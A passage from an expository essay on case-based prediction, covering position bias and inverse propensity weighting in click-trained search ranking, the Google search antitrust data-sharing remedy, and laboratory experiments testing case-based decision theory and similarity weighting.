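For some query, formulas 1 and 2 rank page x above page y, and formula 3 ranks y above x. When the engine is trained on either log alone, it uses formula 1 or 2 and puts x first, but when it is trained on both logs, it uses formula 3 and puts y first. The ranking of pages therefore violates the combination axiom, even though the ranking of formulas satisfies it.

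Google's RankEmbed models are deep-learning models that can find a suitable page even if the query lacks some of the expected words. Google trains them on click logs and scores from human raters. According to testimony the court cites, they needed a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and gave better results. In a model like this, no single number measures a past search's influence, because its effect on a page's score depends on everything else in the training data.

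### Why a better page can stay in second place

People tend to look at the top of a list and may never reach the bottom, so a page gets more clicks when it is shown higher. This is called *position bias*. In a simple model used by Joachims and colleagues, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at that position multiplied by the chance that she finds the page relevant.

Suppose an engine lists an old recipe first and a new, better one second. Everyone looks at the first result, half also look at the second, and people click whatever they see and find relevant.

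| Page | Users who would find it relevant | Chance of being seen | Clicks in 1,000 searches | Clicks divided by chance of being seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old recipe, first | 40% | 100% | 400 | 400 |
| New recipe, second | 60% | 50% | 300 | 600 |

An engine that counts clicks keeps the old recipe first. After 10,000 searches it leads by 4,000 clicks to 3,000, so more data makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If the new recipe had started in first place, it would have led by 600 to 200 and stayed there. The starting order determines which cases the engine collects, and ranking by those cases keeps the same order.

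Some early systems instead inferred preferences from skipped results. If someone clicked the third result and ignored the first two, the system treated the third as one that should have ranked above them. Joachims and colleagues point out that this method produces only preferences that contradict the order shown, so an engine that learns from them tends to reverse its own ranking.

### Weighting a click by the chance of being seen

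The last column of the table shows the standard correction, *inverse propensity weighting*. A page at rank $r$ that a share $\rho$ of users would find relevant gets about $N p_r \rho$ clicks in $N$ searches, where $p_r$ is the chance that a user looks at rank $r$. If each click counts for $1/p_r$, the expected total is

$$N p_r\,\rho \times \frac{1}{p_r} = N\rho,$$

and the place in the list no longer matters. Joachims and colleagues apply the same weights when they compare formulas, and prove that the result is unbiased as long as every relevant page has some chance of being seen. They also allow for careless clicks. If people sometimes click irrelevant pages, and do so equally often at every rank they look at, enough data still leads to the best formula.

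The method depends on how likely users are to look at each position. Joachims and colleagues estimate this by occasionally swapping the top result with one lower down. In the example, 40% of users would click the old recipe in first place and 20% would click it in second, so people look at second place half as often as first.

They tested the method with simulated clicks on web pages whose relevance people had judged by hand. As the number of clicks grew, learning without the correction hardly improved, while learning with it approached the quality of a system trained on the human judgments. With few clicks, however, the uncorrected method did better. The correction gives a weight of ten to a click on a result that only one user in ten sees, so a few such clicks can strongly affect the outcome. Capping the weights reduced this problem.

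They then ran a live trial on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped results to estimate the chance that a user looks at each place in the ranking. The lowest chance among the top 21 places was about 12% of the chance for first place. A formula trained on 21 days of corrected clicks did significantly better with users than the engine's hand-made one.

Underestimating the chance that a user sees a result can do more harm than overestimating it. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) shows that the resulting error depends on $(p-\hat p)/\hat p$, where $p$ is the true chance and $\hat p$ the estimate. If the engine assumes that everyone sees the second result, the new recipe's total falls from 600 to 300, which is no worse than not correcting. If it assumes that one user in ten does, the total rises to 3,000. This agrees with the simulations, where overestimating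 the small chances was tolerable and underestimating them could be harmful.

Estimating the chances from the clicks at each rank, without the swaps, mixes how often people see a place with how good the pages there are. For the recipes, the click ratio is 300/400, which would raise the new one's total to exactly 400, a tie. Averaging over many queries helps only if the pages at every rank are equally good, and search engines try to put better pages higher. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) bases its fixed weights on the click ratio at each rank, and they rise from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. It reports that the usual ways of learning the chances from real search data gave values that did not fall steadily down the page, perhaps because the data also contained invalid clicks and deliberate attacks.

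### A test on Baidu's data

Much of the academic evidence for the correction came from simulations until Baidu released the records of 1.2 billion real search sessions. The researchers who released the records tested four correction methods, and none did significantly better overall than learning from raw clicks. Hager and colleagues suspected flaws in that comparison, partly because even a random ordering scored higher than every model tested. They repeated the comparison with better models and more careful tuning.

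The researchers first confirmed that there was position bias to correct. Because some pages had appeared at different ranks for the same query, they could estimate, without running an experiment, how likely users were to see a page at each rank. Four methods gave similar curves, with that likelihood falling steeply at lower positions. Correcting for the bias also reliably improved click predictions.

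They did not reliably improve the rankings. Hager and colleagues used experts' relevance ratings of pages for about 7,000 queries to score each ranking by how much relevant material it put in the top ten places. These are the scores of the large language models they trained from scratch. A random order scores about 6.69.

| How the model learns from a search | No correction | Inverse weighting | A method that learns the bias along with relevance |
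| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Compares the results shown together | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The uncorrected model that compared results with each other did best, and inverse weighting made both kinds of model worse. In smaller models built on ready-made features, the corrections made little difference. BM25, an old formula that scores pages by the query words they contain and uses no clicks, beat every click-trained model.

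Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. The experts also rated pages far down the list of candidates, while the clicks came only from pages Baidu had already placed near the top. Baidu's ranking may have been too good to improve on in this way. Experts and users may also disagree about what is relevant. Joachims and colleagues had earlier noted that an expert has to guess what users wanted from a query, while each user knows what she wanted.

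That last possibility makes it hard to say what the test means for O'Callaghan's engine. The expert ratings measure what a typical user should want, and the click predictions measure what a user will click given where the page appears. Neither shows exactly which page the user wants. The study covers one engine and one kind of bias, but it shows that a correction that works in simulations may not work on real data.

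### Google's data and the order to share it

In August 2024 the District Court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, mainly through contracts that made it the default engine on phones and browsers. The contracts did harm partly by keeping searches, and the data from them, away from rivals. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of users' searches and clicks. Bing, Google's nearest rival, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. On mobile devices Google received 94.9% of queries and Bing 1.3%.

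The court found that Google uses this data at every stage, from deciding which websites to visit to reordering the results. The advantage was greatest for rare queries. The court accepted that the benefit of additional data eventually diminishes, but said nobody had established at what point.

In its remedies decision of September 2025, the court ordered Google to share some of the data with qualified competitors at least twice. Google must provide the searches and clicks behind RankEmbed and Glue. Glue is an extended log that includes the Navboost data and records what else appeared on the results page. Google doesn't have to hand over the models, the signals it builds from the data or the human raters' scores. The court refused a request for the data that trains Google's generative AI models, because it saw no evidence that the search data had given those models an advantage over competitors.

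Google objected that a rival could use the data to train a language model to imitate its rankings. Training such a model is close to recovering a support table from rankings, but the rival would see only how Google ranked different pages for different queries with the data Google had, not how Google would rank the same pages given other databases.

A further opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) settled the details of the judgment that December, and both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google argues that it won by competing on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The order to share data could still change on appeal,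 and the two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

### The start-up and the incumbent

O'Callaghan illustrates prudence with a search start-up facing rivals "with the experience of Google". The start-up has far fewer cases than its rivals, but that wouldn't matter if it had the same proportion of each kind of case, because a support table's rankings depend only on those proportions.

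The gap matters because a smaller database is more likely to miss rare queries. Suppose Google receives a query ten times in 13 months. If people search Bing for the same things in the same proportions, Bing, with about a sixteenth as much data, should receive that query 0.64 times on average, with a 53% chance of not receiving it at all in that time. This fits the court's emphasis on rare queries.

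A study the court discusses estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results pages on which people click from 23.5% to 24.8%, and raise Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. The study covered only desktop computers, where Bing is already about as good as Google. The court expected smaller engines to gain more, and the head of one, DuckDuckGo, testified that the data could speed up its work by years.

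Prudence can't supply the missing cases, because an imagined search doesn't show which page real users want. Judging similarity well seems a better way around the shortage. With RankEmbed, Google could do more with far fewer cases because it had a good sense of which queries and pages were alike. But Google learned those similarities from its own users' clicks, so it isn't clear that a newcomer could do the same.

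### Where search strains the axioms

Position bias doesn't violate any of the axioms. The engine that counts raw clicks has a valid support table, but it ranks the worse recipe first forever. The axioms don't restrict how a database is collected. For the rankings to be accurate as well as consistent, we must also assume that the predictor's own rankings did not determine which cases she collected, or that she can correct for it if they did.

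The correction also fits the theory if the chances of being seen are fixed. A click in second place is then a different case type from a click in first place, with a support of 2 instead of 1. But the correction can stop fitting when the engine learns the chances from its data. Suppose the engine begins by assuming that 80% of users see the second result. The new recipe then scores 300/0.8 = 375, behind the old recipe's 400. The engine next runs swaps on other queries, none of which involve either recipe, and finds that the chance is 50%. The new recipe's score rises to 600, which puts it in first place. Data that was neutral between the two pages has reversed their order, just as John and Mary's other restaurant choices did, so the combination axiom fails.

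Learned formulas break the axiom in the same way the two search logs did. Argenziano and Gilboa's defence, that the axioms hold between revisions of the similarity function, still applies to part of what an engine does. Google retrains its RankEmbed models from time to time to keep them up to date. If an engine's formula stays fixed between trainings and adds a multiple of each page's click count to the rest of its score, every new click adds the same amount. The formula is then a support table in which each page has a starting score. Retraining can change how much the old clicks add.

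## Whether people predict and choose by similarity to past cases

Researchers cannot inspect how similar two situations seem to a person the way an engineer can inspect a search engine's formula. If they choose the similarity function after seeing someone's decisions, case-based theory can fit nearly any decision. The most useful experiments limit this freedom by fixing the function beforehand, measuring it from each person's choices, or fitting it to a large body of data with only a few adjustable numbers.

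### Thirty markets described in shapes

Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, fixed the function beforehand. They asked 133 students to act as the only seller in 30 unrelated markets and to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units in each. Before each choice, a student saw four past markets, one for each production level, and the profit earned in each. Five conditions, such as wind and humidity, described each market, but students saw them only as coloured shapes, so they couldn't use what they knew about weather and sales.

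A case-based student counts how many of the five shapes a past market shares with the present one, divides by five and multiplies the result by the past profit. One of the 30 screens gives these scores:

| Past market | Shapes in common | Profit | Weighted profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2,380 | 1,428 |
| 2 | 3 | 3,880 | 2,328 |
| 3 | 1 | 5,580 | 1,116 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,240 | 848 |

The theory predicts that she will copy the production level of market 2. Grosskopf and colleagues compared this theory with the simpler rule of ignoring the shapes and copying the production level that earned the highest past profit, here that of market 3.

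Some students learned their profit after each choice and others only at the end. The table shows the number of students for whom each rule predicted more than a given number of the 30 choices.

| Choices predicted | Case-based, profits at the end | Highest profit, profits at the end | Case-based, profits at once | Highest profit, profits at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 7 | 32 of 33 | 20 of 33 | 31 of 39 | 34 of 39 |
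| More than 15 | 13 of 33 | 3 of 33 | 10 of 39 | 8 of 39 |
| More than 20 | 6 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 6 of 39 | 4 of 39 |

The first row is easy to pass, since a student who clicked at random would do so nearly half the time. The chance of passing 15 by luck is less than one in a thousand, so the case-based rule describes a sizeable minority of students. It clearly beat the simpler rule only when students had to wait for their profits.

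A control group of 61 students saw the past markets but not the shapes for the present one, so they couldn't compare the two. In nearly half of the markets, their choices differed significantly from those of students who could.

The experiment is good evidence that people use similarity, but it doesn't test whether they add up support across past cases. Each production level appeared in only one past market, so every score had a single term. A student who copied the production level of the most similar profitable market, using profit only to break ties, would have made the same choice as the case-based rule in all but three markets.

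In *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013) used a task involving urns with unknown proportions of coloured and numbered balls. People chose repeatedly, so cases could accumulate. The study compared case-based choice with reinforcement learning, in which acts that have often succeeded become more likely, and with three criteria based only on an option's best payoff, its worst payoff or a mixture of the two. Radoc (2025) reports in *Colour-coded decisions* that the case-based rule explained the choices better than all four rivals, but that people who followed it earned less than those who followed any of the three simple criteria. The comparison with reinforcement learning is the most informative, because the other three rules ignore how often each payoff occurs.

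### Measuring similarity from choices

Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, inferred similarity weights from each person's choices. They offered 53 students in Rotterdam a choice between two gambles. One paid more the more house prices rose in South Holland over the next month, and the other paid more the more apartment prices rose in North Brabant. Before choosing, the students saw how fast prices of other Dutch homes had risen over the previous three years. The experimenters varied one of these figures until the student was indifferent between the gambles.

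One student saw that house prices in North Holland had risen by 15.9% a year. She preferred the apartment gamble if house prices in Limburg had risen by 100% and the house gamble if they had not risen at all, and she was indifferent at about 19.8%. Suppose that, with the Limburg figure at its true value of 6%, she would also have been indifferent if the North Holland figure had been 9%. Lowering the North Holland figure by 6.9 points would then have had the same effect as raising the Limburg figure by 13.8 points, so the Limburg case would have half the weight of the North Holland case, in the opposite direction.

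The method assumes nothing about the shape of the similarity function, but it does assume that utility is proportional to money. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested that assumption separately and did not reject it.

The theory asks for a choice under each of many databases, but people can't forget one database before they see the next. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore told the students that only some of the figures were true and gave each student a sealed envelope containing a true set. At the end they opened the envelope and paid the student according to the choice she had made for those figures, so it was in her interest to treat every set as if it were the true one.

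The weights were plausible. A rise in Limburg house prices favoured the North Brabant apartment over the South Holland house, so these students gave more weight to a neighbouring province than to the type of home. Apartments in Utrecht counted about as much as houses in North Holland, but in the opposite direction.

The experiment also tested the combination axiom more directly than the others. If support adds up, a third case can't change how much one case counts relative to another. Adding the Utrecht apartment changed the relative weight of the Limburg house (p = 0.007), but adding the Limburg house did not change the relative weight of the Utrecht apartment.

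Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between the cases. When the only other case is a house in North Holland, the Limburg house looks like evidence about the south of the country. When the list also includes an apartment, the Limburg house stands out as a house and supports the apartment gamble less. As with John and Mary, how people interpret a case depends on the other cases they see with it.

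A second experiment with 23 students replaced the ambiguous case with apartments in Limburg and Gelderland, which resembled the North Brabant apartment in both type and location. The students contradicted themselves in 7% of repeated choices, compared with 24% in the first experiment, and none of the theory's predictions failed.

Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that low statistical power doesn't explain this result, because they found other significant differences in the same data. But a test on 23 people needs at least 17 to deviate in the same direction for significance, so it could easily miss a moderate violation. Across both experiments, there were four tests of whether a third case changes a relative weight. If support always added up, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.007, so the violation is probably real. The results fit a theory in which support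 adds up when it is obvious what each case is evidence for, but adds up less well when a case points both ways.

### Lotteries with known odds

In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019) tested case-based choice against expected utility in problems where expected utility makes clear predictions. They acknowledge that Gilboa and Schmeidler did not propose case-based decision theory for such problems. But case-based reasoning takes less effort than calculating probabilities, so people might use it there too.

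The 226 participants saw a blue board and a yellow board, each with 100 closed boxes. A good board had 30 boxes worth £20 and a bad one had 10, and the other boxes were worth nothing. Each participant saw five boxes opened on each board, then stated the lowest price at which she would sell the chance to open one more box on a board chosen at random. Depending on the session, the two boards were independent, had the same winning boxes, or always consisted of one good board and one bad one.

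Someone who follows the basic case-based formula considers only the boxes from the board on offer. If she regards the boards as similar, she also counts wins on the other board in favour of the one on offer. Either way, a win on the other board never counts against the board on offer, although it should when one board is good and the other bad.

With identical boards, prices rose with the total number of wins, and wins on the offered board counted no more than wins on the other. Radoc and colleagues take this as evidence against case-based reasoning, but someone who reasoned from past cases and ignored the colours would show the same pattern. The groups compared also had only 4 to 15 people each. With independent boards, both theories predict that only wins on the offered board matter.

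The opposite boards separate the theories best. Here are two of the possible results:

| Wins on the offered board | Wins on the other board | Chance that the offered board is good | Average payoff from one box | Median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 5.6% | £2.23 | £6.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 94.4% | £5.78 | £5.00 |

Participants asked a higher price for the worse board. Across all the results, prices showed no trend, which neither theory predicts. But when the same participants rated their chance of winning on a ten-point scale, their ratings moved in the right direction in all three kinds of session. Radoc and colleagues suggest that people understood the negative link but found it too hard to turn into a price. If so, the pricing results reflect the difficulty of the task more than a flaw in either theory.

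An earlier experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin (2005) points the other way. People drew a ball from one of two urns and then chose an urn for a second draw. After drawing from one of the urns, the best choice under Bayes's rule was to stay after a loss and switch after a win, because a win there was a sign that the other urn was even better. People tended to do the opposite. A case-based chooser would too, if a win exceeds her aspiration level and a loss falls short of it. But so would anyone using the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has just worked, so the result doesn't show that similarity plays any part.

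In the 2025 paper, Radoc made the irrelevant feature more conspicuous. The 176 participants watched ten draws from a single bingo cage, five with blue tickets and five with yellow, while a lamp of the matching colour lit the cage. Every ball was worth £20 or nothing. Since all the draws came from the same cage and the assistant returned the ball each time, the ticket's colour couldn't affect the chance of winning. Each participant then put a price on one more draw with a ticket of one colour.

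Prices generally rose with the total number of wins, from an average of £3.83 after none to £6.69 after three, as they should under Bayes's rule. But colour also affected prices, in a direction that the case-based formula can't explain. Among people who had seen one colour win more often, the average price was £4.66 for a ticket of that colour and £5.77 for a ticket of the other. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. The difference was significant only when yellow had won more often, and people may also have thought differently about the two colours.

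These participants sorted the draws into similar and dissimilar ones, but they expected past results to reverse rather than continue. This behaviour contradicts the assumption that people expect similar cases to turn out alike. It is not evidence against adding up support, because a win with a blue ticket could count against blue in a support table.

### Learning to sort eight objects

Psychologists have studied prediction from remembered examples for longer than economists have, mostly by having people learn to sort objects into two categories. Nosofsky's model, which generalises an earlier one by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, scores each category by an object's total similarity to the remembered examples in it, as kernel classification does. The model is therefore a support table as long as people don't adjust their attention weights.

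In a 1961 experiment, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects that differed in shape, colour and size, with two possible values for each feature. People guessed an object's category, learned whether they were right, and repeated this until they had mastered the rule. The experimenters compared six types of rule. Under Type I, one feature decides the category, so all squares might belong together. Type II depends on a combination of two features, such as dark squares and light triangles in one category and the rest in the other. Types III, IV and V require all three features. Under Type VI, changing any single feature changes the category.

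We can work out how hard each rule should be for someone with a fixed similarity function. Suppose she has seen every object once with its correct category, weights the three features equally, and judges the similarity of two objects as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance between them when the objects are placed at the corners of a cube. An object's lead is its total similarity to the correct category minus its total similarity to the wrong one. The middle column gives the average lead over the eight objects.

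| Rule | Average lead of the correct category | Rank by difficulty, easiest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type I | 0.95 | 1 |
| Type IV | 0.82 | 2 |
| Type III | 0.76 | 3 |
| Type V | 0.63 | 4 |
| Type II | 0.57 | 5 |
| Type VI | 0.45 | 6 |

Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri found this order in 1996 using colours that differed in hue, saturation and brightness. People find it hard to pick out those features separately, so they can't easily ignore one. But in a 1994 replication of the original experiment, which used shape, colour and size, Type II was the second easiest rule to learn, ahead of Types III, IV and V.

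Learning which features to attend to explains the change. Under Type II, one feature is irrelevant, and if the learner gives it no weight, the average lead rises from 0.57 to 1.01. This doesn't work under Types III to VI, because ignoring any feature makes some objects from different categories look identical. The two experiments are good evidence for second-order induction, since people appear to learn which features matter only when they can tell the features apart. But the experiments don't rule out that people find a verbal rule instead. A rule about two features is easier to put into words than one about three, and some later studies did not find the advantage of Type II.

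Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, asked whether case-based choice could reproduce people's learning over time. They wrote a program that treats each guess about an object's category as an act, scores the two categories with Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula and stores the result. After a correct guess, the program lowers the attention weights of features that differ between the present object and similar remembered ones, and after a wrong guess it raises them.

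They compared the program with people's average error rates for the six rules over 25 blocks of trials, 150 numbers in all. The version that best fit the 1994 data had an aspiration level of 80% correct answers and reproduced most of the rules' order of difficulty. It fit almost as well as the leading models in psychology. Adding up similarities fit better than averaging them. The main discrepancy was on Type VI, which the program eventually learned about as well as the other rules, while people continued to make more mistakes on it.

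With perfect memory, the program learned the rules much faster than people. It never made more than ten mistakes, and it made none after the first 16 trials. To slow it to a human pace, Pape and Kurtz made it forget at random, so that each time it made a choice, it recalled each past case with a probability of 70%.

The sorting results rule out the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which a learner favours whichever category has been right more often, whatever the object. Each category contains four of the eight objects, so a learner has to use the objects' features to do better than guessing.

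### When similar memories crowd each other out

Random forgetting doesn't conflict with fixed support. If someone recalls each case with a probability of 70%, every score is on average 70% of what it would be with full recall, so the order of the average scores stays the same. But her individual choices become less consistent. If three past cases favour x, two favour y, and all count equally, she recalls more cases for x about 58% of the time, more for y about 12% of the time, and equal numbers otherwise. With 30 cases for x and 20 for y, she recalls more for x about 98% of the time.

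Psychologists have also long studied interference, in which similar experiences compete in recall, so that each additional one is harder to retrieve. Whether this is compatible with a support table depends on which memories interfere with which. If every new memory makes all the old ones harder to recall by the same factor, all the scores shrink together and the rankings don't change.

The combination axiom can fail if each memory reduces the weight of other memories of the same kind only. Suppose an insurance clerk judges whether the next claim will be for water damage or fire. She handled four burst pipes in each of two years, along with three kitchen fires in the first year and three car fires in the second. Suppose also that *n* memories of the same kind contribute $\sqrt{n}$ to a score, and that the contributions of different kinds add.

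| Claims remembered | Score for water | Score for fire | More likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 2 | 1.73 | Water |
| Second year | 2 | 1.73 | Water |
| Both years | 2.83 | 3.46 | Fire |

Water ranks above fire in each year alone, but fire ranks above water when the two years are combined. The eight burst pipes reduce each other's weight, while the kitchen and car fires don't. No support table can produce these rankings. She could still use one by counting each kind of claim once, however often it occurred, but she would lose the information in the counts.

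The experiments by Grosskopf and colleagues and by Bleichrodt and colleagues can't detect this kind of interference, because participants could see all the relevant cases on the screen. Tests of fixed support therefore work best where memory matters least, but in everyday prediction people have to retrieve the cases themselves.

### Fitted afterwards or predicted in advance

A good fit to data is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because a researcher can adjust a model until it matches. In *Predicting Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Using Case-based Decision Theory*, Guilfoos and Pape (2016) fitted a version of the sorting program to an experiment on cooperation by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari (2009). People played in groups of four, with new random pairs in each round and a 95% chance of another round. Two players who cooperated got 25 each, and two who defected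 got 10 each. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the other player got 5.

Some players knew nothing about their partner, some saw the partner's past choices, and others also saw an identity number. This design suits a case-based model because the information changes how the problem is described, and therefore which past rounds seem similar. Guilfoos and Pape chose these descriptions before they compared the program with the data, so they could not adjust them to improve the fit.

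The program matched the average rate of cooperation over time more closely than Camera and Casari's statistical model, with only a fifth as many fitted numbers. Its best aspiration level was between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With such a level, a player can return to cooperation after being cheated. Suppose the level is 15 and all rounds seem equally similar. A player who cooperates once and gets 5 gives cooperation a score of −10. She then defects, and if her partners do too, each round lowers defection's score by 5. After three such rounds, defection's score is −15, lower than cooperation's, so she tries cooperating again.

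The comparison doesn't show that similarity matters more than simple reinforcement, because the rival was a regression model that describes the data, not another theory of how people learn. Guilfoos and Pape also set the program's choice between tied acts to match the players' first-round cooperation rate, so the program did not predict that rate. They fitted group averages, which can hide players who follow different rules.

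Their paper does contain a testable prediction. If the same games lasted more rounds, the program predicts that cooperation would start to rise, especially among players who see their partner's record but not an identity number.

According to Guilfoos and Pape, Gabrielle Gayer, Gilboa and Offer Lieberman (2007) predicted in advance that rules would explain the sale prices of homes better than past cases would, and that past cases would explain rents better. A buyer may have to convince a future buyer what the home is worth, and a rule such as "so much per square metre" is easier to communicate than a judgment that one home resembles another. A tenant only has to decide whether she wants to live there. The data supported their prediction.

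This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because the theory had to explain where case-based reasoning would do worse as well as better. But the two markets differ in other ways, and rents or prices may follow a rule for reasons unrelated to how people think.

Field data and laboratory choices could support each other if researchers used values fitted to one task to predict behavior in another. Pape and Kurtz estimated recall and aspiration from how people sorted shapes, and the program has the same kinds of settings when it plays the prisoner's dilemma. If the values fitted to one group's sorting also predicted how the same people cooperated, they would seem to describe the people themselves. If each task needed new values, they would describe only the data from that task.
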